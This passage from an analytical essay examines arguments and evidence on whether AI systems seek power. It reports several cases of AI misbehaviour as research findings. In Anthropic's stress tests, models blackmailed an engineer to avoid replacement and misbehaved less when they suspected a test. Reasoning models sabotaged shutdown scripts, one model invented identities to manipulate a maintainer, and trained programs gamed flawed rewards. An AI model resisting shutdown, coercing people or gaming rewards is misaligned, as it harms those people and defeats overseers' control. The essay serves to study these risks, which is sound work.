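The result doesn't depend on drawing the values at random. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Six of them give the 4 to shutdown and 18 give it to another outcome, which is 3/4 again. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the environment has the right symmetry, then for any goal, at least half of its rearrangements favour the side with more options or leave the two sides equal. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of scoring the game would make it best for the player not to die immediately,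 because death leads only to a "game over" screen.

### Why a trained system is not a random draw

Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but engineers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking.

The toy case shows how much this could matter. If the values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training adds 0.5 to the value of shutting down when asked, the best of the other three outcomes has to beat a number between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability that staying on is best then drops from 75 per cent to about 27 per cent. Even if staying on could lead to a hundred outcomes instead of three, the probability would be just below half. If training adds 1, the probability is zero.

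So training's effect on the value a system places on shutdown can easily outweigh the number of alternatives to shutdown. It is an empirical question whether real training adds such a bonus and whether the bonus persists in situations that never came up in training.

Training can produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a program that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. The reward measured the wrong thing. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its reward was fine, but the program had learned a goal that matched the reward only during training.

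Both of these goals are close to the intended one. This is somewhat reassuring, because such a goal is less likely than a random one to leave out everything people care about. But it also makes the problem harder to detect, since a system with a nearly correct goal will pass most tests.

Turner and colleagues' theorems also assume an agent that acts perfectly in a finite world it can fully observe. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed these assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found the same tendency in many imperfect decision-makers, including some that learn as they go, if changing a setting can redirect them towards many different outcomes.

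Turner has since come to doubt a more basic assumption of the early work, that the reward in training is the system's goal. Reward adjusts how a system behaves, but the system may never aim for it. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans using its own internal values, not about the best possible behaviour for a given reward. On this reading, they imply that we should expect a system to resist shutdown if it plans this way and its values are scattered widely enough.

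### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists what would have to happen by 2070 for AI systems to take power from humanity. Each premise assumes the ones before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
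3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

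The three properties in the first premise do the most to narrow down which systems are worrying. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. *Strategic awareness* means that this world model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people.

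A thermostat fails the second condition because it doesn't plan. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it fails the third. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the conditions either, unless it is using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking for good reason. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. A system that does not seek power can only do as much harm as its existing power allows, and, like Knight's router and MCAS, it won't try to stop people from correcting it.

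He put the probability of the first premise at about 65 per cent and of all six at about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 8 per cent for the other five together if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for all six to more than 10 per cent. He calls these numbers subjective and unstable, and they are more useful for identifying where people disagree than for forecasting.

Carlsmith also wrote that the AI systems of 2021 lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That is out of date. When Mythos 5 invented several identities to win over a software maintainer, it had to plan and have some idea of how the maintainer would react. The first premise is now much easier to accept, so the argument depends more on the third, fourth and fifth.

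### How big does the goal have to be?

Carlsmith describes a 2020 analysis by the AI researcher Richard Ngo as probably the closest to his own. Ngo adds that power is worth seeking only if the goal is large enough for power to be useful, and that the system must also be willing to follow that reasoning to extreme conclusions. For example, someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if they discover that they would first have to bring about world peace.

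Bostrom had anticipated part of this with the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count indefinitely. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

Ngo replies that most goals don't work like this. Someone who wants a coffee doesn't order ten to make sure at least one arrives, even if they can easily afford it. They want to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one. An AI system that learned its goals from ordinary tasks might hold them in the same limited way. On this view, the 32-paperclip agent is possible but peculiar, and so is the machine in the standard story that turns the solar system into a computer to answer a mathematical question.

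Ngo doesn't think this settles the matter. Some people try to influence the whole world, or the next few centuries, although evolution never selected for concern about either. An AI system's goals might likewise extend beyond the tasks it was trained on. Companies also have a financial reason to broaden those goals, because a company that wants an AI system to run a business will want it to pursue results years ahead and in many countries. It is a separate question whether systems develop more consistent goals simply by becoming more capable.

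Ngo's condition seems right, and it means the argument applies to fewer systems. The misaligned purchasing agent, which aims for the smallest invoice, has little reason to seek control of the world.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They say the first premise requires *general* intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, while the second requires only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

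The difference matters because general intelligence seems to include the ability to think about one's goals. A person who had spent ten years making paperclips might wonder whether it was worth it. A superintelligent system that could do everything people can do could wonder too, and might not keep its goal. If it couldn't question its goal, it would lack an ability that people have, and we would need another argument to show that it would outwit them. Müller and Cannon therefore conclude that the two premises can't be used together. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could still do a lot of damage if people designed or used it badly.

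Bostrom had already given one reply in his paper. He uses "intelligence" throughout to mean instrumental skill. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But a system might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully and still be extremely good at prediction and planning, the abilities that determine what it can do to the world.

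A second reply is that an agent can think about its goal without giving it up. An agent considering a new goal has to judge the change by some standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. By that standard, changing is usually a bad idea. A system could understand every argument against making paperclips and still want to make them, as a competent spy can understand the case for the other side without switching sides.

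People do change their goals, as Bostrom acknowledges. He gives the example of someone who has a child knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Human goals may be vague enough for reflection to alter them, and the goals of trained systems may be vague in the same way. Müller and Cannon are right that we can't rule this out by defining intelligence as instrumental skill. But this possibility doesn't show that reflection would lead a machine towards human values, as safety would require.

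Their objection has less force against Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". By "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and his first premise names particular tasks. A system that beats every human at hacking, persuasion and strategy is a threat if it turns against people, whether or not it ever reflects on its life. A critic of this version has to argue either that no system will get that good at those tasks without also becoming reflective, or that being that good at them would not give it enough power to be a threat.

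### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad, also a philosopher, attacks the other thesis. He separates three claims that people tend to run together.

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Most defences of instrumental convergence support the first claim, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Agents usually have several goals at once, and they can reject an action that serves one goal because it conflicts with another.

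He then finds three problems with the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an agent would also gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

The second is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown outcome with many harmless ones, in which the system counts sheep in various ways and can never leave. With nine of these in the toy case, only 3 of the 12 outcomes require staying on, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/4. So either engineers can solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless outcomes, or the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what a system would do.

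A defender can reply that the sheep example is a trick, because almost no goal depends on how a system counts sheep, whereas a great many depend on what happens in the outside world. That seems correct, but we would then be estimating which differences between outcomes a trained system is likely to care about, instead of counting outcomes. We can't get that estimate from the theorems.

The third problem is that counting the ways a person's values could be rearranged doesn't show how likely they were to be dangerous. Someone might prefer helping an old woman across the road to robbing her. They would rob her if the values they place on those two acts were swapped, but it doesn't follow that they had a 50 per cent chance of turning out a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things they could have done, most rearrangements favour crime, but the person is no more dangerous, because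 nothing about them has changed.

Two other philosophers whom Thorstad discusses reach similar conclusions. Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but disempowering humans could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Adam Bales distinguishes several possible meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

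These objections succeed against the idea that catastrophe follows from almost no assumptions. They are weaker against Carlsmith, who makes his assumptions explicit. Against him, Thorstad argues that advanced systems are unlikely to be misaligned badly enough to cause catastrophe, because language models already understand human values well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

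Models could already give good answers to questions about ethics, and current models understand such questions even better. But we want to know whether a model acts on those answers when something gets in the way of its job.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic tested this in its June 2025 report, *Agentic Misalignment*, by placing 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails without asking anyone.

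The researchers varied two pressures on the model. In some runs, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and in some, the company was about to replace the model with a newer one.

The best-known scenario began as a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, the model had access to e-mails implying that it would soon be taken offline and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

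The table combines two summaries of the results. The blackmail rates are from Sluijs, who gives them per 100 runs, and the other three rows are from the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

| Conflict with assigned goal? | Threat of replacement? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, 79% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12% for Llama 4 Maverick |
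| Yes | No | Could be enough to trigger harmful behaviour |
| No | Yes | Also enough to trigger it |
| No | No | Models acted ethically |

VentureBeat reported a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models under both pressures, so Llama 4 Maverick is an outlier. With 100 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gap between 79 and 80 per cent, but not the much larger gap between 12 and 96.

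The last row matters most for interpreting the others, because it shows that the models weren't malicious in general. Their abilities and e-mail account stayed the same throughout, but whether they faced an obstacle to their goal or their continued operation changed. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

According to DLA Piper, the models' written reasoning appeared to acknowledge that their actions were unethical, but they went ahead because of what was at stake. This also counts against Thorstad's argument from moral understanding.

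Some models misbehaved under threat of replacement even when nobody had given them an explicit goal, which fits the theory less well. An instrumental goal has to serve some further goal, and it isn't clear what that would be here. The models may have been imitating how people, or machines in fiction, behave when someone threatens to get rid of them. The distinction makes no difference to the engineer with the affair, but it matters for prevention, because removing the assigned goal wouldn't remove the behaviour.

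The obvious objection is that the setting was contrived. The researchers had closed off the ethical ways for a model to achieve its goal, and the e-mails revealed the affair just when the model could use it. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might well recognise the plot and follow it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

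The experiments were stress tests, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often an AI system will blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The results do show that these models had no reliable rule against blackmail. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, and some will eventually run out of honest options. The Mythos 5 incident is also harder to dismiss as a response to a cue, since the testers hadn't sanctioned anything like it.

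The models' behavior is still far from what Thorstad's third claim describes. They used an available means to protect a goal or themselves, and none of them tried to control anything larger than one company's decision. They also needed the access the researchers had given them. Without the e-mail account, Claude Opus 4 could not have blackmailed anyone, even with the same goal and the same ability to reason.

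Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never misbehaved in scenarios of this kind. But that model was also more likely than earlier ones to say that it was probably in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

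## Do AI systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable?

Instrumental convergence is a worry about systems that pursue a goal persistently enough to deal with obstacles. If greater capability alone makes systems more persistent, developers can't add capability without increasing that danger. If it doesn't, a very capable system might still drop its goal at the first difficulty.

This is hard to test, because a lack of capability and a lack of goal-directedness can produce the same failure. A purchasing agent that overpays for paper might be unable to compare prices, or it might have checked only one supplier when it could easily have checked ten.

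### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that tells these cases apart. They compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved, and count the result of acting at random as zero:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

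Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. One agent measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm, so it scores (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5. A weaker agent can reach only 16 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. It scores (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1 because it used all the ability it had, even though its towers are shorter. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score, and a score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the agent.

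Nobody can directly observe the best performance an agent's abilities allow, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from simpler tasks. In their tests, a model can repeatedly measure blocks that are 5 to 10 cm tall. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging several readings divides the typical error by the square root of their number, so for a 10 cm block it falls from about 1 cm with one reading to 0.2 cm with 25.

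The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task. In each simulation, they added an error drawn from the model's record to each block's true height, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and noted their true heights. The average of 10,000 simulations is an estimate of how tall the model's towers would be if it always measured the blocks as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

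### Block-building tests from early 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
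| Cognitive effort | Work out from given heights how to make two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work out the two towers and build them, despite a 20% chance of each action going wrong at random and occasional irrelevant passages from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure.

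The clearest sign of slack was that every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, but went ahead without them and built a poor pair of towers. Everitt and colleagues found that difficulty with longer texts didn't explain the drop in readings.

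Goal-directedness did not clearly rise with ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given design, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to design the tower, so they scored low on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but still scored very high, because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. With only eight models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

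The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. The order was also similar in another test, where a tower collapsed at a certain height and the model could rebuild it or give up. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

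The method relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks, because a model that held back on every task could look fully committed. Suppose the agent that could reach 18 cm was also careless when it measured single blocks, so the researchers estimated that it could reach only 17 cm. Its score would then be 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the measure covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that takes one reading per block might be pursuing those goals very well.

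These results are now old. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. Most leading models now reason this way, so the 2025 scores are more useful for showing how to run such a test than for predicting how current agents would do.

### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal square, with the whole maze visible to it. They examined the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

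The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls, either because it was less committed to the goal or because it was lost. The researchers therefore trained small programs called probes to work out from the model's internal activity where it placed itself and the goal. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. At least some of the wrong moves may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map, which an observer could not have known from the moves alone.

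Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. In all 100 runs where a locked door blocked the way, the model achieved the instrumental goal of fetching the key and then reached the final goal.

But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The model had some tendency to collect keys even when they didn't help it reach the goal, perhaps because keys usually matter in puzzles. This is similar to, but milder than, the behaviour of the program that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

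Because the study covers one fairly small model, we can't tell whether a more capable one would leave the key alone. The study does show that a competent agent can pursue an instrumental goal after that goal has stopped being useful.

### Goals as predictions

Researchers can also measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned his idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

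Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. We can score an observer's prediction by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and always scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. An observer who thinks that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes goes the wrong way can give the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and scores on average

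0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The improvement in the observer's score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the observer could predict every move with certainty and score 0, so the mouse's goal-directedness would be 0.69. A mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

"Maximum entropy" means that the observer allows for mistakes by assuming the most random behaviour consistent with each level of success. This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. With one decision, each option gets a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the mouse goes for the better option. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, then β = ln 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the 80 per cent. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever β best predicts the behaviour.

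Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its movements just as completely. The method can also search through a family of possible goals, which would help if, for example, people suspected a content recommender of changing its users' tastes but didn't know in which direction.

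Everitt worked on both measures. He and his colleagues point out that earlier approaches like this one mix goal-directedness with capability. An example with two mice shows the difference. For the last column, performance is the percentage of moves towards the cheese, and a mouse that moves at random gets 50 per cent.

| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | Best it could do | Maximum entropy measure | Everitt and colleagues' measure |
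|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sense of smell, often distracted | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Poor sense of smell, always trying | 60% | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |

On the maximum entropy measure, better abilities tend to make an agent more goal-directed almost by definition, since an agent that succeeds more often is easier to predict from its goal. We therefore can't use the measure to find out whether capability makes a system try harder. It may still be the better guide to danger, because the damage from a harmful goal depends on how often the system achieves it.

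### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they argue that a score describes only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and that someone has to choose the model.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are puzzles about extreme cases. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes, wandering at random works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole then depends on how we set up the problem. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could handle some of these cases, because it takes into account what the agent can do.

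A more serious objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player who wins might have wanted to win, or to win in under an hour. We can rule out some of these goals by changing the situation, but others will always fit what we see.

Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice are competing for cheese and one heads away from it, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To model either mouse, we need to model what it expects of its rival, which includes what the rival expects of it. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. A company's purchasing agent that negotiates with a supplier's sales agent would face this problem constantly.

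How researchers describe a goal can change their conclusions about safety. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda specified in the instructions that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared.

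This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's point that we can't simply infer a goal from behaviour. But it also suggests that the choice between two descriptions isn't entirely arbitrary. A model that wants to survive and one that thinks it should finish its work behave alike only until somebody clarifies the instructions. Dennett's approach is meant only to give useful predictions, and a bad description will give worse ones. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about what a system "really" wants. Two researchers who agree on a goal, a setting and a way of modelling the agent can still compute the same score.

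### The hot mess theory

An agent could also try hard on every attempt but pursue a different goal each time, which would make a plan to gain power difficult to carry out. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

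They divided the models' errors into *bias*, which is the same wrong result each time, and *variance*, which is scatter. For numerical answers the rule is

error = bias² + variance

where error is the average squared distance from the target, bias is the distance of the average answer from the target, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance the *error-incoherence*. If the target is 0, it works out like this:

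| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 and a model that alternates between 2 and −2 make errors of the same size. The first behaves as though it were aiming at 2, while the second doesn't seem to be aiming at any particular wrong answer.

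In the summer of 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (in which an agent repairs real software), and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The main result is that longer reasoning came with more scattered errors. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on software repairs that took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time they asked it.

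Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. The researchers therefore split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that this test doesn't rule out. A short argument might lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one could lead to any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than from a weakness in the models. That's a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but anyone who gives an agent a long task still has to deal with the scatter.

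*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents from 11 families of frontier models. Successful runs of a task tended to use software tools in much the same way, regardless of the model. When agents failed at a task they were capable of, they had often drifted away from that approach through an accumulation of random choices rather than a single early mistake.

Some of the drift might be forgetfulness. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between agents that lose track of something they read earlier, agents that never looked for it, and agents with bad values. It proposes testing for the first by repeating the important information just before the agent decides. If that corrects the behaviour, the agent had the right values and lost track of the facts. The author expects forgetting to explain most of the scatter,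 but bases this prediction on experience with coding agents rather than on results from the test.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent that has already paid an invoice can't average over several attempts, because it would have to undo the payment and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually helped a little, but this benefit was much smaller than the harm from unplanned long reasoning.

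### Are larger models more scattered?

The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's open Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no such rise on the MMLU benchmark.

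Two other results fit the hot mess theory better. In one experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The other result comes from Sohl-Dickstein's original survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

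Neither the imitation task nor the survey is strong evidence about advanced AI. As RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the smallest models in the imitation task missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, which is different from having a wrong goal. The survey measured the impressions of 11 people, and a large company can seem incoherent simply because it does many things at once.

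Graham and colleagues found a more basic problem with the measure itself. If a model's most common answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, the measure counts almost all of the model's errors as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once gets 0.125.

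Error-incoherence on a whole test is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and gets the other five right eight times out of ten. That makes 60 wrong answers, of which 10 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or about 0.17. A larger model gets the first five questions right every time and the other five right nine times out of ten. It gives only 5 wrong answers, but all of them differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 5/5 = 1, six times the small model's, even though half as many of its answers differ from its usual ones.

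Graham and colleagues then analysed the study's data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. The largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions by all four measures. They found the same on GPQA.

This is a strong reason to reject the claim that larger models become less consistent. It is a much weaker reason to reject the finding about long reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. Lower accuracy would normally reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on those questions.

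### Consistency in newer models

Graham and colleagues also ran a test of their own on newer models. They wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If a fraction *p* of the answers takes each position, the spread is

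*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

and e^*H* is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they are evenly divided between two positions.

For 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, the average was only 1.06. All 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good result doesn't prove that a model is coherent in general.

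The models that did badly were versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow task. Safety researchers make such models to study how misalignment develops. A version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, its answers included five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1's answers had the same identity every time.

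That version had also become worse at school mathematics, so lost capability might explain some of its inconsistency. But most of the other narrowly trained versions also became less consistent, even though they were as good at mathematics as before. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored consistency in two versions trained on politically slanted economics. Training can therefore change a model's consistency without much change in its measured ability.

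Consistent answers don't necessarily mean consistent goals. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of values better, which suggests that goals become more orderly with capability. But according to Graham and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues later found that models at every level of capability often break a simple rule: if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

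It is also doubtful how much such preferences affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a gap between the preferences that a range of recent models stated and how those models behaved on tasks. They could not afford to test the latest frontier models, where the gap may be smaller.

### Would scattered errors make a capable agent safe?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI system persistently pursuing the wrong goal. In their example, an AI system meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This would still be a disaster, but the system would not be carrying out a plan against people.

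RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence measures only what share of an agent's errors is random, not how many errors it makes. If a plan has 100 steps and any random slip ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the plan in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it in about 90 per cent. If all the slips are random, both agents have an error-incoherence of 1, but the second is far better at carrying out long plans, including harmful ones. Developers are working hard to make agents more reliable in this way, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs.

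One of the study's researchers replied under RobertM's post that the make-up of errors still matters. If a system's unintended behaviour is mostly random, copies of it are less likely to pursue the same unintended goal, and any one copy is less likely to stick to such a goal for long. If the finding holds for much more capable systems, this is reassuring about goals that no one trained the system to have. The researchers also conceded that "incoherence" was a confusing word and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence, and they revised their text.

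The benchmarks can't show whether a model has a hidden goal. The researcher argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something its developers didn't want. But such a model would have no reason to get chemistry questions wrong. It would show bias only where its goal conflicted with the correct behaviour. Anthropic's blackmail experiments created such a situation. If we count blackmail as 1 and restraint as 0, with 0 as the target, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96 per cent gives an error of 0.96 and a variance of 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.04. Variance therefore makes up only about 4 per cent of the error, and bias makes up the rest.

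Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's failure to do what its training rewarded and a mismatch between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. More capability should reduce variance and the model's own failures, but it does nothing to correct a badly chosen reward. For example, a more capable version of the program that put a bucket over its head would still avoid seeing dry tomatoes, and would find a bucket more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the reward is wrong, the mismatch would come to account for most of the error, so they recommend more research on choosing the right training objective.

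## Is a capable system without goals of its own safe?

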